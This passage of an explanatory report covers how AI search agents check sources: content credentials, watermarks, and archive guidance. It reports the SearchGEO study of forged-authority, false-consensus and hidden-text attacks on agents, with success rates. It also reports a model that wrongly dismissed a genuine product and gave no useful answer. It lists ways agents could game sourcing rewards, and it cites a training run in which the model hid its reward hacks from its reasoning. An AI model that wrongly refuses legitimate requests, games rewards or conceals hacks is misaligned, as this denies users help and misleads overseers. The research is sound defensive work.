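A file's edit history can have gaps. If someone crops a picture with incompatible software and then opens it in a compatible program, the next signer vouches for the cropped picture, but the history doesn't record the crop. A checker usually can't test earlier versions because the file no longer contains them. The checker must instead rely on a note that the editing software tested them at the time.

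*ValidationState*, a programmers' reference page on Docs.rs, lists three possible results of checking a record. "Invalid" means the record failed the check. "Valid" means the record is intact and the signature works, and "trusted" means the signer's certificate also leads back to a trusted authority. An agent should not treat "valid" as proof of the signer's identity, since anybody can create a certificate with a famous name on it. "Invalid" doesn't always indicate tampering, because it can also appear when a developer has switched checking off.

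A caption can be false even when the credential is trusted. C2PA states that its system does not assess whether the recorded history is true. If a news agency signs a photograph of a flood in Valencia and someone posts it as a flood in Lisbon, the signature is still valid. If the wrong caption is one of the signed assertions, the signature shows only who vouched for it.

A camera can also sign a picture it didn't take. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) shows an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Adam Horshack, who had found a flaw in a Nikon camera, got the camera to sign the picture, and it passed validation. The signature was supposed to mean that the camera's sensor had captured the scene, but the flaw made that unreliable even though the mathematics worked correctly.

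Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reports that some checking sites still accepted the false pictures. An agent should therefore use a checker that looks for revoked certificates, and record when it ran the check.

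A missing credential doesn't show whether a picture is genuine. Most software doesn't create credentials, and social media platforms and screenshots often remove them. Organisations that use credentials may add them to only part of their output. Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, from October 2026, describes a UK government trial that covers only some of its content, so it is normal for an official picture not to have one.

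Credentials may be more useful for confirming real pictures than for exposing fakes. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, an article on the Japanese site ITmedia, 小寺 (2026) describes this as a change in C2PA's role now that generated video can look just like real footage. A credential from a known news agency could have helped confirm the genuine photographs that chatbots called AI-generated. But as with Exif data, an agent can read the credential only by downloading the original file and running a checker on it.

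### How a watermark differs

A digital watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as slight changes to the brightness of many pixels. Designers try to make watermarks survive compression and cropping, whereas a signature fails if a single bit of the signed content changes. The detector checks for a statistical pattern, so it can miss a damaged watermark or occasionally report one that isn't there.

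C2PA uses watermarks to recover lost credentials. If a platform removes the credential from a photograph, software can read the watermark and use it to find a stored copy of the credential online. Some AI companies instead use watermarks to mark the output of their own models. A detector for one company's watermark can't rule out that another company's model made the picture.

An AI watermark does not show that the content is false. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) criticises the watermark that Anthropic adds to AI-generated text under EU rules, because a simple "AI was used" label also catches people writing in a second language. FADGI distinguishes between AI-assisted work, such as a photograph with less noise, AI-modified work, such as a photograph with an object removed, and AI-generated work. An agent that finds a watermark should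 try to determine which of these applies before deciding what the source can support.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Innocent reasons for a failed or missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one someone recorded | Compression, a new file format, a changed advertisement |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this file | The publisher doesn't sign its files, or the certificate has expired |
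| Content Credential | The record belongs to this file and comes from this signer | A platform removed the record, or the user took a screenshot |
| AI watermark | The marked tool probably produced some of the content | Heavy editing, or a tool that adds no watermark |

### The 2026 recommendations for archives

FADGI's draft recommendations of 26 August 2026 cover what an institution should do after such checks. Staff of US federal bodies, including the Library of Congress and the Smithsonian, wrote the draft with outside specialists, mainly for libraries, archives and museums.

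The draft has four levels. An institution first plans what authenticity and provenance information it needs, then sets up procedures for collecting it, then requires standard formats, and finally tests whether all this works. It applies these levels to six areas:

- awareness of the information
- protection against tampering
- the link between the information and the item it describes
- records of AI use
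- users' ability to check claims
- whether the information will survive a change of software

An archive may reach the highest level without digital signatures or the most advanced technology if its methods suit the claim and the risk. For instance, it might alter a test file and confirm that its system detects the change. FADGI wants the archive to be able to state which claim it is testing, what evidence would settle it, how it evaluates that evidence, and what it does if the result is unclear.

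The draft allows for results other than "genuine" or "fake". Institutions should record failed, incomplete and indeterminate checks as well as successful ones, and have a procedure for following them up. In records of AI use, they should separate verified information from statements by an identified source and from information that nobody can independently verify.

Suppose an agent finds an agency's signed photograph but can't reach the service that lists revoked certificates. It should record that the signature matched and that the certificate's status is unknown, then try again later or look for the photograph on the agency's site. If it recorded only "failed", a later step might treat the photograph as a forgery.

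This advice is sensible, but it is a first draft for public comment and presents no experiments. It also assumes an institution with staff and time, while an agent may have to handle dozens of pages in a few minutes.

### Lookalike addresses, invented institutions and false agreement

Most web pages have no signature on their text, so an agent has to judge who is behind them in other ways. As heise online explains, the padlock in a browser shows that the connection to the named site is secure. It does not show who is behind the site, because the owner of a lookalike address can get a certificate for that address and the same padlock.

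Suppose the Callow Mill council's site is callowmill.gov.uk. Only public bodies can register names that end in .gov.uk, but anyone could register callowmill-gov.uk, where a hyphen replaces the dot. An agent should compare the exact address with one from an independent source, such as a government list of councils, and not rely on a link from the doubtful page. This check is important because models rely heavily on domain names, as the TREK experiments showed.

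An invented institution is harder to detect, because there is no real one to compare it with. Its site may have a serious-sounding name, a list of experts and a report that looks like a journal article. The agent can look for evidence that the site's owner doesn't control, such as an entry in a company or charity register, a library record for the journal, or earlier publications by the experts. Other pages that repeat the institution's own description don't help confirm that it exists.

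A person who wants to promote a claim can make it look as if several sources agree by publishing it as a report, a news story and a forum discussion under different names. Dates, shared wording and common ownership may reveal the connection, but if the pages share no text and don't cite one another, an agent's only clue may be that it doesn't recognize them.

### How often manipulated pages succeed

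*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such pages change an agent's recommendation. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplement to take or which password manager to use. The researchers invented a product or service for each question and wrote pages promoting it. When the agent searched, the test system replaced one to three of the ten results with these pages.

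The study tested 13 models on 308 cases each. The search results were clean in 44 cases and included manipulated content in the other 264. The manipulation counted as successful if the final answer recommended the invented product, even with a warning to consult a professional. The table shows the success rates for six of the models and the average for all 13.

| Model | All manipulations | Forged authority | False consensus | Both, with pages citing one another |
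|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The first column also includes manipulations that used hidden text or misleading search snippets, which succeeded in 0.3 to 2.4 percent of cases on average. Hidden text succeeded more often against Gemini 3 Flash when it resembled evidence (18.2 percent) than when it gave the model an instruction (2.3 percent). Chen and colleagues think safety training has taught models to refuse suspicious instructions but not to question false evidence.

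The combined manipulation also succeeded more often in cases about consumer technology (65.7 percent) than in those about finance (18.2 percent). Models may have more information about established investments than about the many small software products on the market, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

In a further experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, false consensus succeeded in 39 percent of cases with one page, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single forged page or changing where the pages appeared in the results made little difference. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone could sway models, but they tested older models on a different task. Removing duplicate pages would do little to protect this model at least, because the harmful pages looked like separate sources.

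Some answers moved towards the invented product without recommending it. Such answers made up 15.0 percent of the failures under the combined manipulation. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 8 of them in its 264 answers.

The models that resisted best did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, which suggests that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches and was still misled more often than either, so searching more is not enough on its own.

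A warning in the instructions helped only partly. It told models to rank sources by reliability, check that domains were authentic and look for two or three independent sources. The overall success rate of manipulation fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. But looking for several sources is poor protection when one person has supplied several, and the combined manipulation still worked on Gemini 3 Flash in 68.2 percent of cases, slightly more than without the warning.

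These rates don't show how often agents are wrong in ordinary use, because the test guaranteed that a manipulated page would appear in the first search. A score of zero in 264 cases is also compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, or possibly higher because the cases reuse the same 44 questions. GPT-5.4-mini took the test, and also wrote the original pages and judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of its judgments in a sample, which makes serious bias less likely. The study predates the newest models, including GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

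### Rejecting genuine sources

Every product in SearchGEO's manipulated pages was invented, so a model could score perfectly on the main test by refusing to recommend anything unfamiliar. The clean cases don't measure this caution, because Chen and colleagues used them to check that models didn't recommend the invented products unprompted, not to count how often models dismissed real ones.

A small side experiment did test for wrongful rejection. The researchers asked two models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant, in ten situations where a bad add-on could do serious harm. The search results were genuine. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which no manipulation had fooled, denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate in eight of the ten cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time.

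When false consensus was added to the results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented add-on in all ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten and gave the command to install it. GPT-5.4-mini had scored nearly perfectly in the main test, but it did not do as well on this product, which its training had probably covered less.

The wrongful rejections may have been specific to OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no such errors in three clean cases about another AI assistant or in eight about ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the add-on would only read information, the model stopped denying that the product was real, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. These samples are far too small to estimate a general error rate, but they do show that a model's resistance to fakes and its recognition of genuine sources need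 separate tests.

Even a small rate of wrongful rejection matters when most sources are genuine. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 pages, of which 20 are forged, and rejects 95 percent of the forged pages and 5 percent of the genuine ones. It will reject 19 forged pages and 49 genuine ones, so about 72 percent of the pages it rejects will be genuine.

The genuine sources most often mistaken for fakes would probably be those that leave few traces, such as a new charity, a village museum, a newspaper in a small language or a witness who needs to remain anonymous. Like an invented institution, these can lack a long-standing domain, a named author and mentions on other sites. An agent should call such a source fake only if it has positive evidence, such as text copied from an older page, a registration number that belongs to someone else, or a denial from the organisation the source claims to represent.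 Without such evidence, the agent has only failed to confirm that the source is genuine, and should keep looking or use the source with that limitation in mind.

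## Training and instructing agents to check sources

Developers can improve an agent's source checking by giving the agent better tools and instructions, without changing the model. Instructions won't help an agent date a photograph if it has no way to find older copies.

### Tools and instructions

Many of the checks described so far need one of three tools:

- A reverse image search tool should return the matching pictures as well as the pages and their dates, so that the agent can confirm that the pictures are copies and not just similar scenes.
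- An archive tool takes an address and a passage and returns the captures just before and just after the passage appeared.
- A metadata reader opens the original file and reports its Exif data and any Content Credentials, including whether the signature is valid and who issued the certificate.

Such tools can make a large difference, as they did to the evidence GPT-5.5 gave in the EviScene test. But an agent may not call a tool when it should, and every call takes time and money. The developer can have software automatically run cheap checks, such as testing links, and reserve the archive tool for answers that depend on a date.

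Instructions can also change which sources an agent chooses. In Anthropic's account of building a research system, quoted by the blogger Willison, human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search results) over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding rules of thumb about source quality to the instructions "helped resolve this issue". Anthropic also advises developers to start testing immediately with a few examples instead of waiting until they have hundreds.

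Rules about types of site can backfire. A rule that ranked news sites above personal blogs would have favoured the Callow Mill page, and Anthropic's examples of good sources include blogs. Having the agent judge each page before answering is safer. This helped two models in the TREK experiments when the collection included republished and fabricated pages.

Models do not always follow instructions, or even their own plans. Zhao and colleagues, who audited the 256 Yuanbao answers, also had the small model Qwen3-4B answer 256 questions from supplied documents. In 74 cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cite sources, but only eight of those answers contained a citation. Training can make models cite and check sources more often.

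### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The four training studies described below all use a version called GRPO, which works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A program or another model gives each attempt a reward, r.
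3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group. It calculates the "advantage", (r − average) / spread, where the spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The software adjusts the model so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts give the right answer and receive 1, while the other six receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

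A model trained with rewards can learn to search without demonstrations, but it learns only what the reward measures. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to one question, all correctly giving the year 1945. The first cites two independent sources. The second cites three pages that all trace back to one source. The third ignores a conflicting source that the search found, and the fourth cites a conflicting source as support. A reward for correct final answers gives all four a score of 1, so training reinforces them equally.

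In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's reasoning was not based on the information it had received, which they call evidence fabrication. For Search-R1, an agent trained mainly on the correctness of its answers, they found evidence fabrication in the reasoning behind 24.14 percent of wrong answers and 7.57 percent of right ones. Under such training, an agent that remembers or guesses the right answer gets the same reward as one that finds it in a source, so it may rely on its memory even when its memory is wrong.

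### Rewarding independent sources

To reward the way an agent uses evidence, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model to check each answer against up to six questions. This reward model takes in the user's question, the documents the search found, and the answer with its citations. As in the audit, it stops at the first question the answer fails and labels the answer with that question's number. An answer that passes all six is labeled 7.

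The fifth question depends on the fourth. If the sources agree, the reward model checks whether the answer overstates or understates what they agree on, and a pass ends the test. If they conflict, it checks whether the answer says which source takes which side, then asks the sixth question. The label becomes a reward between 0 and 1:

score = (label − 1) / 6.

An answer that cites three reprints of one report gets the label 3 and a score of 0.33. This reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

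Few ordinary answers reach the later questions, so Zhao and colleagues built 4,607 examples by adding documents to real search results and rewriting the answers. They used these to train Qwen3-4B as the reward model. On their benchmark, the share of labels it got exactly right rose from 38.3 to 83.9 percent.

They then used the reward model to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write better-sourced answers. The documents were fixed, so training could change the model's answers but not its searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in this training, labelled the answers Qwen3-8B gave to 512 questions before and after training.

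| Label | Question the answer failed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the main claim cite an existing, relevant document? | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Do at least two cited sources support it? | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Do those sources have at least two independent roots? | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | If the retrieved sources conflict, does the answer notice? | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Does it correctly describe the agreement or the conflict? | 53 | 123 |
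| 6 | Does it weigh the conflicting sources soundly? | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | None | 25 | 50 |

The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of the gain came from the first question, because 166 fewer answers lacked a valid citation. Among answers with a valid citation, the mean rose only from 3.88 to 4.32.

The model also became somewhat better at using independent sources. Of the answers that reached the third question, 43 percent failed it before training and 35 percent afterwards. The number of failures in the table rises because far more answers reached that question after training.

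The study covers one starting model and mainly Chinese material, and it doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. Zhao and colleagues recommend using their reward together with a correctness check.

### The honest ceiling

When every document that supports a claim has the same evidence root, a truthful answer can't pass the third question, so its label can't be higher than 3. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the honest ceiling. A higher label means that either the judge made a mistake or the agent has learned to present reprints as independent confirmation. They describe this check but don't report how many answers exceeded the ceiling, so some of the measured improvement could come from either problem.

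A single mistake by the reward model can have a strong effect on training. Suppose the agent writes eight answers to a question whose documents all derive from one source. Seven get the label 3 and a score of 0.33. The eighth describes two reprints as separate investigations, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1. Only the eighth answer scores above the average of 0.42, so it is the only one that training makes more likely.

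The reward also favors redundant links, even when all the labels are right. An answer that cites only the original report gets the label 2 and a score of 0.17, while one that adds a reprint gets 0.33, though the reprint adds no evidence. After training, the number of answers with one supporting source fell from 42 to 4, and some of that drop may come from redundant links.

When all the pages trace back to a single original source, a developer could fix this by giving full marks to an answer that cites the original and makes clear that the other pages depend on it.

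### Learning to find the paper an author cited

If the developer knows the right source, the reward can be much simpler. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, removed the citation from each, and trained a model to find the missing paper. The reward was 1 for choosing the cited paper and 0 for anything else. The model could take five actions, such as searching the Semantic Scholar index or reading a paper, and it never saw the passage's reference list.

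Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 350 passages from 2024 and tested it on 299 from 2025. Its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 59.8 percent. It also improved on biomedical papers, from 42.9 to 54.1 percent, although its training covered only computer science. Without this training, GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7 percent on the main test and the larger Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0 percent, so a developer might gain more by choosing a stronger model.

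The agent can choose only a paper that its searches have found, so

accuracy = share of targets found × share of found targets chosen.

This was 58.6 percent × 84.2 percent for the original model and 68.1 percent × 87.7 percent for the trained model, so most of the gain came from better searches. One passage, for example, said that a model's decision to refuse a harmful request is "mediated by a single direction". The original model drifted into searching for cognitive psychology and neuroscience, while the trained model kept the passage's distinctive words in its searches and found the paper immediately.

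The test is easier than ordinary research because Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose target appeared in the top 20 results for a simple query built from the passage. Taking the first result of one fixed query found 35.5 percent of the papers.

The paper an author cited is a convenient target because software can check whether the agent chose it, but it isn't always the best source. When Choi and colleagues had 100 of the passages reviewed, the cited paper directly supported the passage in 68 cases and only provided background in 20. Another paper could plausibly have fitted 15 of the passages. An agent that chose one of these alternatives would receive the same reward as one that chose an irrelevant paper.

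In one passage, the author credited FlashAttention, a method for running language models efficiently, with saving GPU memory, and cited the paper on its second version. Both the original model and the trained one chose the paper that introduced the method. Choi and colleagues count this as a genuine error. That is right if the task is to find the paper the author meant to cite, but a reader who wants to know where the memory saving came from might prefer the models' choice.

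The reward is well suited to training an agent to find a paper from a description, but less suited to training it to decide which source deserves credit or to report that it has found none. A wrong choice and no choice both receive 0, so the agent loses nothing by guessing.

### SOAR and DeepRubric

Huang and colleagues designed SOAR to show whether an answer came from a document or from the model's memory. For each query, the system retrieves documents and separately prompts the model to generate relevant information from memory, without including the earlier reasoning. The model then receives both, indicates which one it is using, and gets extra reward if its answer matches that source.

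A small model fabricated evidence at a rate of 4.05 percent with SOAR and 16.08 percent with Search-R1. Among correct answers, the rates were 1.34 and 7.57 percent. In Huang and colleagues' figures, keeping documents and memory separate brought the overall rate down to 6.75 percent without the extra reward. This suggests that the separation accounted for most of the reduction, although they describe the extra reward as the primary driver.

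*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) develops rewards for long reports. Developers often have a language model read a research question and write criteria for scoring the report, but the model may lack information about what a good report should contain. DeepRubric instead divides a topic into smaller questions, finds documents that answer them, and only then uses that evidence to write the research question and the scoring criteria. The criteria determine half the reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and the use of search tools.

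Zhu and colleagues tested DeepRubric's criteria on 750 reports by replacing three to five facts in each, such as names, dates and years, with plausible false ones. The criteria failed to score the original above the altered version in 6.13 percent of pairs, compared with 13.20 percent for criteria written from the question and a set of search results. A reward based on specific evidence is therefore more likely to penalise a wrong date in a report.

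SOAR checks where a short answer came from, and DeepRubric checks what a long report contains, but neither checks whether the documents are genuine. SOAR's training documents came from Wikipedia, and DeepRubric's came from Wikipedia and scientific papers. If the Callow Mill page were among these documents, SOAR would reward an answer that matched it, and DeepRubric might make the bridge's closure a scoring criterion.

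Huang and colleagues also tested SOAR with misleading documents in 5 percent of the training examples, choosing examples where the model's memory was sufficient and the document was wrong. SOAR's fabrication rate rose by 0.33 percentage points, compared with 2.15 for Search-R1. They present this as a strength, but an agent that checked its sources properly would have rejected those documents.

### What a reward for dating would need

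There appears to be no published work that trains an agent to date web pages using archives and other search tools. The closest work covers narrower tasks. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey, defines document dating as estimating a document's creation time from its text. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) trains a classifier to do something similar. Such a classifier could flag a page dated 2026 that reads like one from 2011, but it couldn't find the original.

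*Time-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to infer when an event happened. If the model's answer is m months from the true date, its accuracy score is

R = e^(−αm),

where α is between 0.07 and 0.1. At α = 0.1, an answer that is one month off scores 0.90 and one that is a year off scores 0.30. This encourages the model to get close even when it can't be exact. But it rewards a single best guess, and an agent that dates sources should report the range that its evidence allows.

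One way to do this is to compare the agent's date range with the range that the available evidence justifies:

score = days in both ranges / days in either range.

In the earlier example, the evidence placed the disputed passage between 14 April and 3 May 2021, a range of 20 days. An agent that gave exactly that range would score 1. One that answered "April or May 2021" would score 20/61, or 0.33. One that named a single day within the range would score 1/20, or 0.05, even if that day were correct.

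The developer has to know what the evidence justifies, which is difficult on the live web because pages and archives change. A fixed collection of pages, pictures and archive captures would solve this. It would need several kinds of material:

- Pages with known origins, such as Wikipedia articles with their edit histories.
- Copies with altered dates, mixed with honest pages. If every page in training had a false date, the agent would learn to reject all displayed dates.
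- Genuine pictures with false captions that people have actually used, with each caption also paired with a picture it fits.
- Cases where "cannot be determined" is correct. The developer could include the same page twice, once with the archive captures that date it and once without them. An agent that always gave a date would fail one version, and an agent that never did would fail the other.

The altered material must not be recognisable by its form. When Zhao and colleagues first added documents to real search results, a simple rule identified 90.5 percent of the additions with no false alarms. The rule flagged documents with a standard date format, fewer than 900 Chinese characters, and none of the stray text that usually comes with a downloaded web page. A model could have learned this rule instead of how to compare sources. Zhao and colleagues then matched each added document to the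 style of those around it, and the rule no longer identified any of them.

The reward model already gives credit for one kind of "cannot be determined" answer. An answer passes the sixth question if it states that a conflict can't be settled, names the missing evidence and avoids a confident conclusion. A reward for dating sources could require the same, and a reward for calibrated confidence could also discourage guessing.

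### How agents could game these rewards

Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. The table lists some ways this could happen with rewards for sourcing, and a possible defence against each. These risks follow from how the rewards work, but the studies did not observe them.

| What the reward measures | How an agent could game it | Possible defence |
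|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | Describe reprints as separate investigations | Include questions whose documents have one root, and look for scores above the honest ceiling |
| A match between the answer and its declared source | Answer from memory, then look for any page that agrees | Change the fact on the page and see whether the answer changes |
| Number of searches | Run searches and ignore the results | Reward only searches that produce evidence for the answer |
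| Correct use of "cannot be determined" | Give up on every difficult source | Include similar cases where the evidence is available |

A reward for opening an archive could fail in the same way as one for searching, because an agent could open captures without reading them. Even when agents don't game the reward, rewarding a useful step doesn't always help. When Choi and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for finding the cited paper in any search, accuracy after training on 350 passages was 52.0 percent, compared with 59.8 percent without the bonus. With 1,000 training passages, the bonus made no clear difference.

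Evaluators should use a different judge from the one that gave the rewards, as Zhao and colleagues did. A rising training score may show only that the agent has learned the reward model's weaknesses. A second judge can share some of those weaknesses, so people should also read a sample of answers and open the cited pages.

Evidence from Google suggests that penalising an agent for admitting shortcuts in its written reasoning, such as "I have not opened this page, but I will cite it," could make shortcuts harder to detect. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the reward put pressure on the model's reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model did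 not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. Google did not use the small run for any production model, and the effect could be larger or smaller for a research agent.

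A developer can use the log of tool calls to penalise an agent for citing pages it didn't open, without penalising its reasoning. People can then still read the reasoning to find shortcuts that the log doesn't reveal.

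## Reporting what remains uncertain about a source

Even an agent with good tools and training will often finish its checks without a full answer. It may know that a text existed by 2013 but not who wrote it. Describing the text as "likely from 2013" would be vague. A US intelligence directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, but most readers have never seen that definition. Even an exact probability would leave out how the agent arrived at the date and which other dates are possible. Several professions have more informative ways to record partial knowledge.

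### Notations for partial knowledge

Library and archive cataloguers write "1862" if the item bears the date and "[1862]" if they worked it out from other evidence. They write "[1862?]" if the year is only probable, and "circa 1862" means around that year. An agent could write the date on the Callow Mill page as "14 March 2026", because the page displays it, and the true date of the text as "[2011]". The brackets show that the year does not appear on the page, which "likely 2011" would not.

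Auction catalogues use fixed phrases for a painting's connection with an artist. "Attributed to Rembrandt" means that the cataloguer thinks Rembrandt probably painted at least part of it. "Workshop of Rembrandt" means that someone in the workshop painted it, possibly under Rembrandt's supervision, and "after Rembrandt" means that it is a copy of a known work. "Workshop of" need not express doubt, because a cataloguer may be quite sure that a picture came from the workshop. It describes a kind of authorship that "likely by Rembrandt" cannot express. An agent needs similar phrases for texts, such as "reprinted from a council notice" or "rewritten from an agency report".

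Intelligence services often grade the source and the information separately, using the Admiralty code. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) describes the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) describes the information. A report graded E1 comes from an unreliable source, but other sources confirm it. An F for the source or a 6 for the information means that the analyst has no basis for a judgment. These two grades would be especially useful to an agent, which could give a village museum's new website an F without implying that the museum is unreliable.

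First Draft's visual verification guide for photographs uses traffic-light colours to grade the answers to the organisation's five questions. On whether a picture is the original, the guide gives the lowest grade to one that was online before the event it supposedly shows, and the highest to one that the source sent directly to the reporter, who has then spoken to the source. A picture gets only a middle grade if the reporter finds no other version online and no sign of manipulation in the shadows and reflections. The same picture can be green for where it was taken and red for who took it, and a single rating of "likely genuine" would hide that difference.

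Uncertainty about dates can be written in a notation that software can also read. The Library of Congress' *Extended Date Time Format* points out that ordinary computer dates can't distinguish "approximately 1984" from "we think it is 1984 but aren't certain". The first is a claim about a period, and the second expresses doubt about a particular year. The Library's *Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) Specification* (2019) has a sign for each, and ways to write many other kinds of incomplete date. The table applies its rules to results an agent might have.

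| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2011? | Possibly 2011, but not certainly |
| 2011~ | Around 2011 |
| 2011% | Around 2011, and even that is uncertain |
| 201X | Some year from 2010 to 2019 |
| [..2013] | 2013 or an earlier year |
| [2021-04-14..2021-05-03] | One day from 14 April to 3 May 2021 |
| [2021-04,2021-08] | April or August 2021 |
| XXXX-08-XX | Some day in August, year unknown |

An agent would write [..2013] if the earliest copy of the Callow Mill text it had found was in a 2013 forum post. The last two rows of the table suit dates worked out from shadows.

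A range of possible dates is easy to confuse with a period. The slash in 2021-04-14/2021-05-03 means that something, such as an exhibition, lasted from 14 April to 3 May. If someone wrote a passage on one unknown day between those dates, the agent needs to use the square brackets instead. The agent may also find older symbols in catalogues, because a 2012 draft of the format used "u" where the current version uses "X".

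EDTF cannot record the evidence behind a date or what the date refers to. An agent still has to state in words whether [..2013] means that the text was written by 2013 or that it was published by then.

### Separate statements for date, author, place and authenticity

An agent should report the date, author, place and authenticity of a source separately, because the evidence for each can differ greatly in strength. Suppose it has investigated a photograph and gives a confidence of 0.9 for the date, 0.8 for the photographer and 0.7 for the place. If the three are independent, the probability that all are right is

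0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

A reader who sees three fairly confident statements may not realise that there is an even chance of at least one mistake. Reporting only an overall confidence of 50 percent would be no better, since a reader who needs just the date could reject a date that is 90 percent certain.

The three are seldom independent. If the agent has found the picture agency's own record, it probably has all three right, and if it has mistaken one flood for another, it may have all three wrong. Without knowing how they are related, one can only say that the probability of a fully correct answer is between 0.4 and 0.7. It can't be higher than 0.7, the probability that the least certain of the three is right. It can't be lower than 0.4, because the chances of error are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the chance of at least one error is at most 0.6, which it reaches if no two errors ever occur together.

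The agent should report authenticity separately because a genuine picture can have a false caption, and because a check may have no clear result, as FADGI's draft for archives recognises. It should also explain what it means by "authentic", since "the file matches the copy on the agency's website" and "the picture shows the Callow Mill footbridge" are different claims.

### Calibration and the Brier score

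An agent's confidence figures are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the agent is right. For example, about 80 percent of the dates it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. A developer can't check this with a single date, and needs many sources whose dates are already known.

The Brier score measures how good such figures are. For each answer, take the stated confidence, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. Suppose an agent is right six times in ten. If it always states 90 percent, its score is

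0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.

If it always states 60 percent, the score is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

More generally, an agent that states confidence q and is right with probability p has an expected score of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the penalty for stating the wrong confidence. It is zero when q equals p, so an agent can't improve its score by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

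The second part remains even when the agent is honest. The agent can reduce it only by telling its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose it dates 100 pages. It gives 90 percent confidence to 50 of the dates, of which 45 are right, and 30 percent to the other 50, of which 15 are right. It is still right 60 times in 100, but its score falls to 0.15. The reader also knows which dates to check, which would not be possible if every date were marked 60 percent.

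Researchers often also report expected calibration error and AUC. To calculate expected calibration error, they group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is 0.30 for the agent that always states 90 percent and zero for the one that always states 60 percent. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

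### Training models to state their confidence

To discourage the guessing that a simple right-or-wrong reward allows, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from that reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the most on average by stating exactly p, and its average reward is then p². This increases with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right.

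Some other proper scoring rules would remove that second incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would score −0.19 on average. The model could score higher by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which would score 0.

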